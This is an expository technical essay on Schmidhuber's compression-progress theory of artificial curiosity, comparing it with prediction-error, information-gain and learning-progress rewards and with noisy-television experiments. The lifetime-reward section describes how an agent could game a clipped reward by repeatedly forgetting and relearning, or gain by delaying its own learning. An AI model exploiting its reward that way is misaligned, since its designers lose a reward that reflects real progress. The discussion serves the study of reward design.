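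This penalty for slowness is mild. A 500-bit program that runs for a billion steps scores about 530, and a 515-bit program that does the same job in a million steps scores about 535. The first program gets the better (lower) score despite being a thousand times slower. A robot that has to predict the next second of video within a second could not use such a slow program. For such agents, Schmidhuber sets a fixed limit on the computation per prediction, and the learning algorithm has to improve the compression within that limit.

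None of the three measures depends on what the predictions are for. A bit saved in predicting the wallpaper counts as much as a bit saved in predicting the location of the petrol. This is deliberate, since the agent does not know in advance which knowledge it will need, but a better score does not necessarily make the agent better at its tasks.

### Testing both predictors on the same data

With a measure of quality in place, intrinsic reward is the difference that learning makes:

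r_int(t+1) = C(p(t), h(≤t+1)) − C(p(t+1), h(≤t+1))

At time t the agent has a predictor p(t), learned from the history so far. It acts, observes the result, and learns a new predictor p(t+1) from the longer history. It then tests both predictors on the longer history and receives the improvement, measured in bits, as its reward. If learning has made the predictor worse, the reward is negative.

Schmidhuber allows other ways of comparing the two costs but calls the difference the most obvious choice. His 2007 paper states the formula with the two predictors in reverse order, which would punish the agent for every improvement. This is evidently a slip, because the same paper orders them correctly when describing the agent's learning loop, and the 2008 paper corrects the formula.

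Schmidhuber insists on testing both predictors on the same data. Suppose the history takes 500 bits to encode, and 100 new readings add 200 bits under the old predictor, for a total of 700. The agent then discovers a pattern that reduces the total to 560, so its reward is 700 − 560 = 140. If each predictor were tested only on the history it had learned from, the reward would be 500 − 560 = −60, and the agent would be penalized for a real discovery. The history almost always takes more bits to encode as it grows, so under this comparison the agent would learn to avoid new observations.

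In *Coherence Progress*, Schaul, Pape and colleagues reject rewarding growth in the history's compressed size as a sign of novelty, because random observations, unrelated to anything before them, would then earn the most. They also reject dividing the compressed size by the history's length, because the agent could then improve its score by staring at a blank wall. For example, a history of 1,000 random bits has a compressed size of one bit per symbol. Adding 9,000 blanks raises the total to perhaps 1,060 bits but lowers the average to about 0.11 bits per symbol, a ninefold improvement.

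Comparing recent errors is misleading in a similar way. When an agent walks from a blue box full of noise to a red box it already knows, the number of bits it needs per reading falls from two to almost nothing, even though it has learned nothing. According to *Computational Curiosity (A Book Draft)* (2015), Schmidhuber's early implementation compared prediction errors between successive situations, and later researchers refined this by measuring the improvement of separate expert predictors locally. The formula above removes the problem because the agent's change of place affects both of the bit counts it compares equally.

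The test still covers only the agent's own past. It can show that the new predictor describes this past more briefly, but Schmidhuber only assumes that it will also predict the future better.

### A worked example

An agent might observe 1,000 bits consisting of the same 10-bit pattern repeated 100 times. Before it notices the repetition, it has to store all 1,000 bits. Afterwards it needs 10 bits for the pattern, about 10 for the total length and perhaps 50 for the instruction to keep repeating, or about 70 in all.

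| What the agent observes | Cost with old predictor | Cost with new predictor | Intrinsic reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The repeated pattern, for the first time | 1,000 | 70 | 930 |
| Another 1,000 bits of the same pattern | about 70 | about 70 | 0 |
| 1,000 coin tosses | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 1,000 zeros from a dark room, for the first time | 1,000 | 60 | 940 |

Each row gives the number of bits needed to encode those observations alone, except the second, which covers all 2,000 bits of the pattern. The agent earns a reward of 930 once and then nothing, however long it keeps watching, because the old predictor already predicts the additional bits. It also earns nothing from the coin tosses because, apart from rare accidents, no predictor can shorten them.

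Schmidhuber's example of the opposite extreme of boredom is the dark room, whose unchanging input soon becomes completely predictable. But an agent that has never seen darkness must first learn to predict it, and in the table it earns slightly more reward from the zeros than from the pattern. The reward measures how many bits a regularity saves, so a trivial regularity that covers a lot of data earns more than a subtle one that covers little. Once the agent has learned to predict the zeros, the room gives no further reward and becomes boring.

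Learning is often gradual, but this doesn't change the total reward. If the encoded length of the pattern falls from 1,000 bits to 600, then to 200 and finally to 70, the agent receives rewards of 400, 400 and 130, which again total 930. Surrounding noise also has little effect on the reward. If the patterned bits sit among a million random ones, the noise adds a million bits to the encoded length both before and after learning, so it cancels out. The agent loses only about 20 bits of reward for recording where the pattern begins. A reward based on the percentage saved would be almost zero, since the total length falls by less than 0.1%.

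### What happens if the compressor is perfect

Schaul and colleagues point out that an ideal compressor, which always finds the shortest program for its data, can't make learning progress. They treat a compressor as a method for turning data into a shorter code, and the ideal method never needs to change.

Schmidhuber's formula can also be read with p as the particular program that reproduces the history so far. For example, an agent may have seen the numbers 3, 5 and 7 and stored them as "odd numbers from 3". When 11, 13 and 17 follow, it can keep the old program and add exceptions for the missing 9 and 15, or it can switch to "prime numbers from 3". On this reading, unlike the first, even an ideal learner can be curious, because it earns a reward whenever the new program is shorter than the old one with its exceptions.

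Schaul and colleagues use a fixed compressor to separate how interesting the data are from how much the learner has progressed. They measure how much better the parts of a history compress together than separately, and then how much a new observation increases this. In one test, the computer started with the Wikipedia article on humans and repeatedly added whichever article increased the measure most. It chose the articles on the chimpanzee, the hippopotamus, the jaguar and the leopard, and never chose the empty or randomly scrambled articles that were also available.

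The learner can make progress without new observations by finding a shorter description of data the agent has already stored. Schaul and colleagues compare this to thinking through past experience. Schmidhuber therefore says his agent can have fun either by improving its compression of old data or by acting to obtain new data and then learning to compress it.

### How the controller and the compressor work together

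The formula suggests that the agent learns and tests its predictors between one time step and the next. In reality this can take much longer than a step. Schmidhuber therefore lets the controller and the compressor run side by side, each at its own pace. At every time step, the controller does the following:

1. It uses the history, or parts of it, to choose an action and carries it out.
2. It observes the result.
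3. It checks whether the compressor has issued an intrinsic reward. If not, the intrinsic reward for this step is zero.
4. It updates its way of choosing actions, using the new observation and the reward.

Meanwhile, the compressor repeats a slower cycle until the agent dies:

1. It sets aside the current predictor as p_old and takes a snapshot of the history, h_old.
2. It tests p_old on h_old to obtain C(p_old, h_old).
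3. It runs the learning algorithm on h_old, which produces a hopefully better predictor, p_new.
4. It tests p_new on h_old to obtain C(p_new, h_old).
5. It sends the controller the reward C(p_old, h_old) − C(p_new, h_old).

Both tests use the same snapshot, so observations that arrive in the meantime cannot distort the comparison. They enter the next snapshot.

The drawback is a delay between an action and its reward. Suppose the compressor takes a snapshot at step 1,000, just after the agent has looked into a red box. The two tests take 100 steps each and the learning takes 300, so the reward arrives at step 1,500. By then, the agent may have opened twenty other boxes, and a simple learning method that credits the latest action would credit the wrong one. The reward is also a single number for the entire history, so it doesn't identify which observations made the improvement possible. Herrmann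 and Schmidhuber still listed this in 2026 as one reason interest is hard to learn.

Schmidhuber gives the controller an additional input that signals when an evaluation begins, so that it can at least learn how long rewards take to arrive. He adds that some reinforcement learning methods, namely AIXI and the Gödel machine, can in theory deal with such delays optimally. In the 2010 version, some of the controller's actions can start the learning algorithm, so the controller can learn when running it is worthwhile.

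Frequent rewards are hard to combine with tests on the agent's whole history, because each test takes more computation as the history grows. An agent that lived for a million steps and tested both predictors after every step would make about a trillion test predictions, compared with a million predictions for acting in the world. If it started a new cycle only when its history had doubled, it would make about four million test predictions, but its last reward would cover half of its life.

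Every implementation that Schmidhuber reviewed in 2010 avoided the full test. His systems from the 1990s checked only parts of the history, or the recent effects of learning on the network, and used a constant amount of computation per step. In *On Learning to Think*, the world model instead stays frozen while the controller acts, then retrains in a "sleep phase", possibly on a random selection of past episodes.

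Such shortcuts weaken the guarantee that the same-data test was meant to provide. A predictor might save 300 bits on the selected episodes but, because of forgetting, need 500 more bits for the others. The partial test would show a gain of 300 bits, when the full test would show a loss of 200. In 2008 Schmidhuber listed as future work the question of when one can measure learning progress both accurately and efficiently.

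### Beauty and interestingness

Schmidhuber also states the theory for continuous time, and here he gives the quantities more ambitious names. The beauty of some data D for an observer O at time t is the negative of the number of bits the observer needs to encode the data:

B(D, O(t)) = −(number of bits O needs at time t to encode D)

Something is more beautiful when the observer needs fewer bits to describe it. The 2008 paper says that beauty is proportional to the number of bits, which would make noise the most beautiful. Its next paragraph instead calls the shortest description the most beautiful, and the 2010 survey adds the missing minus sign.

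Interestingness is the rate at which beauty changes:

I(D, O(t)) = ∂B(D, O(t)) / ∂t

The symbol ∂ denotes a partial derivative, so here the data stay fixed and only the observer changes. This derivative is the continuous form of the same-data test. On Schmidhuber's web page, the version for separate time steps is B(D, O(t)) − B(D, O(t−1)), and the intrinsic reward is the interestingness of the entire history.

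In the worked example, the beauty of the repeated pattern rises from −1,000 to −70. If this takes 100 seconds at a steady rate, the interestingness is 9.3 bits per second during that time. Afterwards it is zero, so the pattern is boring to this observer even though its beauty has reached its maximum. Schmidhuber calls an unusually large gain in compression a discovery.

Both quantities depend on the observer. His standard example is a compressor that has processed many faces and stores a prototype, so it only has to record how a new face differs from the prototype. A face close to the prototype takes few bits, so this observer finds it beautiful. An observer with a different prototype would judge differently. Earlier mathematical theorists of aesthetics, such as George David Birkhoff in 1933, sought an ideal ratio between the expected and the unexpected. Schmidhuber's definition needs no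 such ratio because it is based on how the number of bits changes as the observer learns.

Taken literally, the definition of beauty would make a blank page more beautiful than any painting. Schmidhuber avoids this by comparing only things that the observer already classes as comparable, such as two faces, but he doesn't define what makes them comparable. He also excludes pleasures that come from external reward, such as a hot bath on a cold day or a song that recalls a first kiss. The intrinsic reward needs neither restriction because it depends only on the change in how well the agent predicts or compresses its own history, so a reader can accept his account of curiosity without accepting his account of beauty.

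The agent maximises the sum of its rewards over the rest of its life, without discounting, so Schmidhuber's frequent statement that it maximises the steepness of its learning curve is only loosely true. Learning the pattern in ten seconds gives a steeper curve than learning it in a hundred, but both yield 930 bits. Speed matters only because the agent will die and could use the time saved to learn something else.

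### What the rewards add up to over a lifetime

The definition has a consequence that is easy to miss when one looks at a single step. Let a(t+1) be the arrival cost of the newest data, meaning the number of bits they add to the history under the predictor the agent already has:

a(t+1) = C(p(t), h(≤t+1)) − C(p(t), h(≤t))

Replacing the first term of the reward formula with this gives

r_int(t+1) = a(t+1) + C(p(t), h(≤t)) − C(p(t+1), h(≤t+1))

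The last two terms are the total cost after one round of learning and the total cost after the next. When one adds up the rewards of a whole life, each of these totals appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, except the first and the last. What remains is

r_int(2) + … + r_int(T) = C(p(1), h(≤1)) + a(2) + … + a(T) − C(p(T), h(≤T))

Lifetime intrinsic reward therefore equals the starting cost, plus what each new piece of data cost on arrival, minus the final cost of the whole history. This is simple rearrangement and holds for any predictor and any world. The following short life starts with a history that costs 50 bits:

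| What arrives | Arrival cost | Total before learning | Total after learning | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new pattern | 1,000 | 1,050 | 120 | 930 |
| Noise | 1,000 | 1,120 | 1,120 | 0 |
| The first pattern again | 0 | 1,120 | 1,120 | 0 |
| A second, harder pattern | 600 | 1,720 | 1,320 | 400 |

The rewards add up to 1,330. The formula gives the same result, because 50 + 2,600 − 1,320 = 1,330.

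The agent cannot change its starting cost, so it has to raise the arrival costs and lower the final cost. Data do this if they seem to need a long description when they arrive but turn out to have a short one. Noise raises the arrival costs and the final cost equally, and familiar data raise neither. An agent could also look for data that seem random at first but come from a short program. *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) discusses such data.

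The arrival costs arise only because the history keeps growing. In *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, Mittal and Gupta (2026) analyse a reward for improvement on a fixed set of test data that the agent can neither choose nor inspect. They prove that the total reward is exactly the starting loss (a measure of prediction error) minus the final loss. If the loss falls from 5 to 2, the agent earns 3 in total, whatever happens in between. The agent can never earn more than the starting loss minus the lowest possible loss.

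Schmidhuber's agent can keep earning reward, with no ceiling on the total, for as long as it finds something new to learn. This suits a theory of lifelong curiosity. But the agent also chooses the data on which it is tested, so a high lifetime reward does not show that it has become better at predicting anything outside its own history.

Both sums rely on negative rewards. Mittal and Gupta show that if the designer rounds every negative reward up to zero, a predictor can alternate between a worse and a better state and collect a reward each time it recovers. In the worked example, an agent that kept forgetting and relearning the 10-bit pattern would earn 930 bits per round. With the plain difference, forgetting brings a reward of −930 bits, so the agent gains nothing overall. Schmidhuber's general formula allows any function of the two costs, including the rounded version.

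Finzi and colleagues use a quantity closely related to the lifetime sum as a rough estimate of how much structure a neural network has learned. They add up the network's loss on each piece of training data when it first arrives, then subtract the final network's loss on the same data. On a graph of the network's loss during training, this is the area between the curve and its final level.

They tried this on cellular automata, rows of cells in which each cell repeatedly updates based on its own state and those of its two neighbours. A network trained to predict rule 15, which is periodic, learned it almost at once, while one trained on rule 30, which looks random, made no progress. With rule 54, which mixes order and disorder, the loss kept falling slowly, and the estimate of absorbed structure was much higher than for the other two. These results match the behaviour of the red boxes, the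 blue boxes and the dark room, but they come from real neural networks and a training set of 100 million tokens.

The lifetime reward also subtracts the size of the final predictor, which can greatly reduce it. If describing the predictor required storing all its training data in their original form, the agent would save nothing. The agent makes a net saving on the 10-bit pattern because it learns a rule that fits into 70 bits from 1,000 bits of data.

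Another, less welcome consequence of the sum is that slow learners can earn more reward. Suppose the 1,000 bits of the pattern arrive in ten batches of 100. One agent recognises the pattern after the first batch. It used 100 bits to encode that batch on arrival and needs almost none for the later ones, so its lifetime reward is about 30. Another agent recognises the pattern only after the tenth batch and earns 930. Both have seen the same data and end up with the same predictor.

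In the 2007 design, the learning algorithm runs independently, so the controller can't delay it, although the controller can gather new data faster than the algorithm can process them. In the 2010 version, actions can start the learning algorithm, so the controller could gain by delaying learning, because intrinsic reward alone rewards it for having been ignorant when the data arrived. But it also has reasons not to wait too long, since it may die first, and a pattern learned early may help it find others or obtain external reward.

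## Surprise, prediction error, information gain and learning progress

Schmidhuber describes intrinsic reward as a measure of surprise or novelty. Both terms have several precise definitions, and agents built on different definitions behave very differently, especially when they encounter noise. Between 1990 and 2002, he and his colleagues built four kinds of curious agent, each with its own measure.

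### Shannon surprise

In the information theory that Claude Shannon founded in 1948, the surprise of an event depends only on the probability q that the observer gave it beforehand:

surprise = log₂(1/q)

An event's surprise is also the ideal number of bits for encoding it, so a fair coin toss has a surprise of one bit. If each pixel on a 100-by-100-pixel screen turns black or white at random, every frame has a surprise of 10,000 bits, and the thousandth frame is as surprising as the first. No other signal on this screen is as surprising, on average, to a well-informed observer.

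Schmidhuber rejects this measure for curiosity because an observer watching the thousandth frame has nothing left to learn. He calls data surprising only if they contain a regularity that the observer does not yet know but can learn. An astronomer who finds a law in old measurements makes a great deal of learning progress, although she observes no new event to which Shannon's formula could apply.

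### Prediction error (1990)

The 1990 agent received reward in proportion to its predictor's error. With squared error, the reward is

r_int(t+1) = ‖x(t+1) − pred(t+1)‖²

Squared prediction error is close to Shannon surprise. If a predictor models its errors as normally distributed with fixed variance, the two measures differ only by a scale factor and an additive constant.

The agent consisted of recurrent neural networks, which feed their activity back into themselves and so can remember earlier inputs. One network predicted the next input, and an extra output unit learned to predict that network's error. The controller learned to choose actions that would raise this unit's output, so it favored situations in which the predictor was likely to fail. Schmidhuber expected the predictor to learn from these failures, so that its error would shrink and the agent would move on to something it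 could not yet predict.

Rewarding prediction error works only where a large error means the predictor is about to improve. If the input is noise, or a regularity too complicated for the network to learn, the error stays large and the controller keeps being rewarded for staying. Schmidhuber calls his original assumption optimistic in the 2010 survey, and the experimental successes he lists begin with the agents of 1991.

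### Improvement of the predictor (1991)

The 1991 agent received reward for changes in the error instead. Schmidhuber described two ways of measuring them. The first adds a "confidence network", which learns to estimate how large the predictor's error will be in a given situation. After each observation both networks learn, and the reward is the drop in the estimate:

r_int = (estimated error before learning) − (estimated error after learning)

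When the agent observes noise, the confidence network's estimate of the predictor's error rises after some observations and falls after others, so the rewards cancel out. The weakness is that the agent earns reward when this estimate falls, even if the predictor has not improved. If the network initially estimates an error of 1 for a blue box and the true average is 0.5, the agent earns a total reward of 0.5 as the estimate falls, although its predictions are no better. This false reward ends once the estimate is accurate.

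In the second method, a separate network learns to predict how the predictor's output will change through learning, and the reward is the absolute value of this expected change. This method needs no error estimates. Suppose a predictor moves a tenth of the way towards each value it observes. A fair coin gives 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and the predictor currently predicts 0.5. Heads moves the prediction up by 0.05 and tails moves it down by 0.05, so the expected change is zero and the coin brings no reward. If a lamp is always on (1), the prediction moves up from 0.5 by 0.05, then 0.045, then 0.0405. The lamp therefore brings reward until the predictor has learned that it is always on.

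The network must average the changes before taking the absolute value. If it took absolute values first, the coin would yield a reward of about 0.05 per toss forever. But taking the absolute value at the end also rewards the agent for any steady change in its predictions, including one that makes them worse.

Schmidhuber tested a curious agent in an artificial world with 100 states, whose reactions were partly random and partly deterministic. The agent used Q-learning, which estimates how much future reward each action will bring in each situation. In the best case, its predictor's error fell ten times faster than that of an agent exploring at random, because the curious agent soon concentrated on the states where its predictions could still improve. The comparison measured error only on the deterministic reactions, which is reasonable because the random ones can't be predicted. However,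 random exploration is a weak baseline.

### Information gain (1995)

Squared error is a crude measure in a world of chance. A predictor that gives heads a probability of 0.5 is right about a fair coin, but its squared error never falls below 0.25. Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1995), in *Reinforcement Driven Information Acquisition in Non-Deterministic Environments*, therefore rewarded changes in the agent's probabilities. The best known of their measures is relative entropy, also called the Kullback–Leibler distance. If p_before(k) and p_after(k) are the probabilities of outcome k before and after learning from an observation, the information gain is

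IG = Σ_k p_after(k) × log₂( p_after(k) / p_before(k) )

In the earlier example with two candidate worlds, finding a pattern in a red box raised the agent's probability for a pattern in the next red box from 0.5 to 0.82. The Shannon surprise of the find is one bit, but the information gain is only 0.82 × log₂(0.82/0.5) + 0.18 × log₂(0.18/0.5), or about 0.32 bits. The same formula gives 0.53 bits when applied to the weights of the two candidate worlds, which changed from 0.5 each to 0.9 and 0.1. Pierre Baldi and Laurent Itti called their version of the measure "Bayesian surprise" in 2005.

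The 1995 agent counted how often each action in each state had led to each next state, and it used the observed frequencies as its probabilities. Storck and colleagues tried three rewards: the relative entropy, the change in the entropy of the estimated distribution, and the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities. Their test world had ten states with ten actions each. In nine states, every action had a fixed result, and only one action led on to the next state. In the tenth, every action led to any of the ten states with equal probability.

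The following figures show how far the agents' estimated probabilities were from the true ones, summed over all actions. Lower is better.

| Actions taken | Random exploration | Reward for change in entropy | Reward for change in probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 2.97 | 67.73 | 65.49 |
| 8,192 | 3.72 | 4.08 | 3.88 |
| 16,384 | 4.11 | 2.44 | 2.30 |
| 262,144 | 1.07 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The curious agents did much worse than random exploration at first, because they needed time to find out where they could learn something. They overtook it only after more than 8,000 actions in a world with just 100 combinations of state and action. Their advantage was far greater in a world with 100 states and 100 actions. The random explorer needed 1.6 billion steps there to bring the entropy of its model to 459, close to the true value of about 460.5, while the curious agent needed 26 million, about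 60 times fewer. Neither table of results includes the relative-entropy reward, although Schmidhuber's later papers describe the 1995 work in terms of that measure.

The random state attracted these agents. This was sensible, since its probabilities were the only thing in that world that took long to learn. But it also shows that an agent rewarded for information gain studies noise until it knows the probabilities, rather than avoiding the noise from the start.

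How quickly the agent loses interest depends on the formula. Storck and colleagues state that all three rewards shrink in proportion to 1/n after n observations. For a coin, this is true of the absolute changes but not of the relative entropy, which shrinks as 1/n². After 100 tosses, half of them heads, one more toss changes the two probabilities by a total of about 0.0099, and after 1,000 tosses by about 0.001. The relative entropy falls from about 0.00007 bits to 0.0000007 bits. An agent rewarded for absolute changes can therefore accumulate unlimited reward from a coin, while the total reward from relative entropy is finite.

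Another problem with the table was that the agent earned nothing for discovering that a switch always turns on the light. It received no reward the first time it tried an action, and if the result never varied, its estimate of that result's probability stayed at 100% from then on. Giving every outcome an equal starting probability would have avoided this.

The experiments did not settle whether such curiosity helps an agent with other goals. Storck had tested this in a 1994 student project, where exploration made the agent collect external reward faster in one environment and more slowly in another.

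### Bets between two modules (1997–2002)

None of these agents could discover a rule that required a program to express it. Schmidhuber's 1997–2002 system had two modules, the "left brain" and the "right brain", which could both write programs in a universal programming language. A program could act on the world, do calculations with the results and store them internally. *Learning One Abstract Bit at a Time* (2022) gives an example of a question the modules might generate: will storage cell 15 contain the number 5 after a program runs until it reaches a special interrupt?

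One module proposes such an experiment and bets on the outcome. The other can decline, or accept by predicting the opposite. The system then runs the program to check the outcome. The winner receives a reward of 1 and the loser −1. Each module therefore gains reward by finding experiments whose outcomes the other confidently mispredicts. Once the loser has learned to predict the outcome, the experiment no longer earns either module a reward, and they have to find a new one.

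An earlier agent had to predict every detail of its next input, such as every pixel. The modules can instead choose an abstract property of the input to predict and ignore the rest. They also take computing time into account. Both try to earn as much reward per unit of time as possible, so a long experiment needs a higher expected reward than a short one.

Schmidhuber reports that the system went through several stages of development, with and without external reward, and built more complex programs from simpler ones. He also reports that the bets sometimes helped the system collect external reward faster. But he thought future versions should use a more powerful learning method.

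The reward in this game measures disagreement between the two modules, not knowledge. Their rewards always sum to zero, however much they learn. If both make the same wrong prediction, neither will bet against it, and the system has no incentive to test it. Under the formula for compression progress, correcting the prediction would earn a reward if the correction shortened the compressed history.

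### A dark room, white noise and the digits of π

Schmidhuber compares these measures on three test cases: a dark room, white noise and the digits of π, which look random although a short program can compute them. In the digits counted so far, every short sequence occurs about as often as it would by chance. A predictor that uses only frequencies or the last few digits will therefore do no better than guessing.

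| Measure | Dark room | White noise | Digits of π, for a statistical predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon surprise | Soon zero | High for ever | High for ever |
| Prediction error (1990) | Soon zero | High for ever | High for ever |
| Improvement of the predictor (1991) | Positive at first, then zero | About zero on average | About zero on average |
| Change in probabilities (1995) | Zero from the start | Positive, then fading | Positive, then fading |
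| Bets (1997–2002) | Zero once both modules know the room | Zero on average | Zero on average |

All five measures soon make the dark room boring, so it does little to distinguish them. White noise distinguishes the first two from the rest. A bet on a coin toss, for instance, wins as often as it loses, and the penalty for running the experiment makes it slightly worse than doing nothing.

In the last column, the agents of 1991 and 1995 treat the digits of π as they treat noise. Schmidhuber presents this as a limitation of statistical predictors, which cannot find what he calls algorithmic regularities. Storing a thousand digits of π takes about 3,322 bits if nothing is known about π. If a predictor finds a 500-bit program that computes them, it saves about 2,800 bits and receives a correspondingly large compression-progress reward.

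The betting modules can in principle find such a program, because they search among programs. A module that has found it can offer bets on whether the next digit is 5 or higher and win every bet its opponent accepts. But an incomplete program for π usually predicts the digits no better than chance, so the modules get no signal that they are getting closer. They may stop betting on π long before they find the program.

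### The noisy television

Researchers kept using prediction error despite Schmidhuber's 1991 warning. It doesn't require comparing an old predictor with a new one. In 2018 Yuri Burda and colleagues trained agents with prediction error as the only reward in 54 environments, most of them Atari video games. The agents still often scored well. Burda and colleagues explained that a player who dies returns to the start of the game, which the agent already predicts well and so earns little reward for seeing again.

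They also put a television in a maze and let the agent switch it to a random picture. The agent then learned to reach the goal far more slowly. This experiment gave the noisy television problem its name, and later researchers treat the problem as the standard test of a curiosity reward.

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, define the problem by splitting each observation into a part that follows from the state of the world and the agent's action, and a random part that does not:

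observation = g(state, action) + ε

More data can reduce an agent's uncertainty about g (epistemic uncertainty) but not its uncertainty about the noise ε (aleatoric uncertainty). The prediction error includes both, so when ε is large, the agent gets most of its reward from noise. The noise may occur regardless of what the agent does, or the agent's actions may trigger it, as with the television in the maze.

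An early fix changed what the agent predicts. The Intrinsic Curiosity Module, which Deepak Pathak and colleagues introduced in 2017, predicts only the features of the next observation that help identify which action the agent took. Flickering leaves on a tree do not depend on the agent's actions, so the module learns to ignore them. But it still rewards prediction error, so it fails when the noise depends on the agent's actions.

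Blad, Längkvist and Loutfi (2026), in *Gradient-Momentum Coupling*, found that this can happen without a television. Their agent had to cross a chain of rooms and could see only a small area in front of it. When it turned, it saw something it could not have predicted from the previous view. Turning is also easy to recognise from two successive views, so the module kept exactly the features that stayed unpredictable. With six rooms, the agent spent so much time turning that it did little better than an agent without curiosity.

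### Subtracting the noise

Augustine Mavor-Parker and colleagues published a more direct repair in 2022. Their network predicts the next observation and also how much random variation to expect. The agent then subtracts the expected variation from its error. In the notation of Hou and colleagues, where f is the prediction, Σ the predicted variation and λ a weight, the reward is

r_int = ‖s(t+1) − f(s(t), a(t))‖² − λ Σ(s(t), a(t))

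For a fair coin that gives 0 or 1, the best prediction has an average squared error of 0.25. Once a network has learned to predict a variation of 0.25, the average reward with λ = 1 is zero, but until then the coin looks interesting.

Hou and colleagues observed this delay in a test with images of handwritten digits. An image of a 0 always led to the same image again, while an image of a 1 led to a random image of a digit from 2 to 9. With Mavor-Parker's method, the rewards for both transitions fell to zero after about 400 steps, but until then the random images earned a larger reward, so an agent would have preferred them.

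This method filters out noise but does not measure learning progress. The remaining reward is still a prediction error, which may not shrink if the agent keeps watching. The filter also cannot distinguish true randomness from a pattern that the network cannot learn. If the network were shown the digits of π, it would learn to expect a large variation, and the reward would vanish as it does for the coin.

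### Measuring progress with neural networks

Hou and colleagues returned to the principle of 1991 with a method called Learning Progress Monitoring. One network predicts the next observation, and another learns how large the prediction error was, on average, before the first network's latest update. The reward is

r_int = (expected error before the update) − (error now)

Both errors are logarithms of the mean squared error, so an improvement from 2 to 1 brings as much reward as one from 0.02 to 0.01. This fits the idea of compression quite well, because if the errors are normally distributed and the predictor also learns their variance, halving the mean squared error saves half a bit for every number the agent has to encode. But the method ignores the size of the predictor, and it tests progress only on the current observation. The network has not yet learned from that observation, so the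 reward is high where earlier learning has improved its predictions.

In the test with handwritten digits, this reward was similar for the fixed and the random images from the start, and it reached zero for both after about 150 steps. Hou and colleagues then compared several methods in a maze with 2,176 positions, once without noise, once with a wall of flickering pixels, and once with an idle action that replaced the agent's view with a random photograph. Their agent visited an average of 1,348 positions, 7.6% more than the next best method. The advantage came from the two noisy mazes; without noise, another method, which rewards the agent for reaching places far from those it remembers, did slightly better.

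A test with a car in a valley shows the same trade-off. The figures are the percentage of possible position and speed combinations that each agent reached. In the noisy version, the agent had an extra action that froze the car and produced a random observation.

| Reward | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5 | 67.0 |
| Disagreement among several predictors | 91.2 | 61.0 |
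| Error in features that depend on the agent's actions | 90.9 | 12.8 |
| Error minus expected variation (Mavor-Parker) | 33.0 | 13.2 |

Learning Progress Monitoring clearly protected the agent from noise, but four of the six other methods explored more when there was no noise. Its lead over the disagreement method in the noisy version is uncertain, because each figure is an average of only five runs and its results varied widely. The evidence from Atari games is stronger, with 128 runs per method. Learning Progress Monitoring came first in four of six settings there. In Space Invaders, it lost only 3.9% of its score when the researchers added noise, while the method that scored highest without noise lost its entire score.

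Hou and colleagues also proved that, under their assumptions, their reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain, here the relative entropy between the probabilities of the model's parameters after and before the data. They therefore call the reward a "monotone indicator", but the inequality does not prove that the two always increase together. It implies only that the information gain is small when the reward is small, so a large reward can still accompany a small information gain.

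Blad and colleagues look for progress inside the predictor. When a neural network learns from an observation, the gradient specifies how each of its parameters should change to reduce the error. Momentum is a running average of past gradients. Their reward multiplies the two for each parameter i, divides by a scale s_i and adds up the absolute values over all d parameters:

r_int = (1/√d) × Σ_i | gradient_i × momentum_i / s_i |

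Noise pulls each parameter back and forth, so the momentum and the product both stay near zero, while a regularity keeps pulling in the same direction. Schmidhuber's 1991 example uses the same idea, with changes that cancel out for noise but add up for a pattern. He also suggested predicting the changes in the model's weights, but did not test this.

Blad and colleagues let agents choose among four groups of images in which 0%, 50%, 67% or 75% of the labels were irreducibly noisy. An agent rewarded for prediction error spent most of its time on the noisiest group and learned worse than one that chose at random. The agent with the new reward neither favored nor avoided noise. It chose all four groups about equally often and learned no better than the random agent.

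In another experiment, each image kept a fixed but arbitrary label, so the network could learn them all by memorising. Here the new reward did track progress, because the agent turned first to the groups whose error was falling fastest. But it again learned no faster overall than an agent choosing at random. The new reward gave a practical gain in the chain of rooms, where an agent using it in place of prediction error still reached the goal when there were six rooms. The results covered 50 runs per setting.

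Blad and colleagues acknowledge that their reward cannot separate useful learning from memorisation. Compression progress has a similar limitation. If the same images recur, memorising their arbitrary labels also compresses the history, provided that the agent saves more bits on the repetitions than it needs to store the labels. The two methods from 2025 and 2026 have not been compared directly in the chain of rooms. Blad and colleagues left out Learning Progress Monitoring because, they argued, its second network would make the comparison less direct.

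### Oudeyer's objection: chance fluctuations

In 2007, Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and Verena Hafner objected to Schmidhuber's 1991 method. As they understood it, the method compares the error in predicting a situation before and after the agent has experienced it. They argued that this comparison is sensitive to chance because it relies on a single experience, and that it works only for systems that learn slowly rather than memorising a situation at once. Their own robots used "intelligent adaptive curiosity", which divides possible situations into regions and tracks how the average error in each region changes over time.

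In the earlier coin example, the predictor gives heads a probability of 0.5, the coin lands heads, and learning moves the prediction to 0.55. The squared error for this toss falls from 0.25 to 0.2025, an apparent improvement of 0.0475. Tails would have produced the same improvement. Comparing errors on the latest observation alone therefore shows apparent progress at every toss, because learning always moves the prediction towards the latest outcome.

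Schmidhuber replied that his 1991 system was designed for such fluctuations, since the small changes cancel each other out in the network that predicts them. He added that his general theory avoids the problem altogether if the agent always tests its predictors on the entire history. In the coin example, with a history of 1,000 tosses, half of them heads, moving the prediction from 0.5 to 0.55 raises the total squared error from 250 to 252.5, so the full test correctly registers a small loss. Testing on the entire history also works for fast learners, because an agent that learns a pattern at once receives the whole reward at once.

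His reply works for the theory but less well for practical agents, none of which tested their predictors on the whole history. Later work supports Oudeyer's concern. Hou and colleagues proved that comparing the model with a single earlier version can give a negative reward even when the agent has gained information, so they use an expected error. Blad and colleagues found that a reward based on the difference between successive average errors resisted noise but made the agent's choices swing back and forth.

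Oudeyer and colleagues also wrote that Schmidhuber had studied how curiosity speeds up learning, but not how an agent's behaviour develops from simple to complex. Schmidhuber pointed to the stages of development in his betting system, which they had overlooked. He also criticised their robots for looking only one step ahead, which makes them prefer a small intrinsic reward now to a much larger one two steps away.

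### Friston's agents and the dark room

The neuroscientist Karl Friston has proposed that brains minimise a quantity called free energy, which is an upper bound on Shannon surprise. Under simplifying assumptions, free energy equals prediction error. In Friston's account, an animal can reduce this error by changing its expectations to fit what it senses, or by acting so that what it senses fits its expectations. The controller in Schmidhuber's 1990 agent instead chose actions to maximise prediction error.

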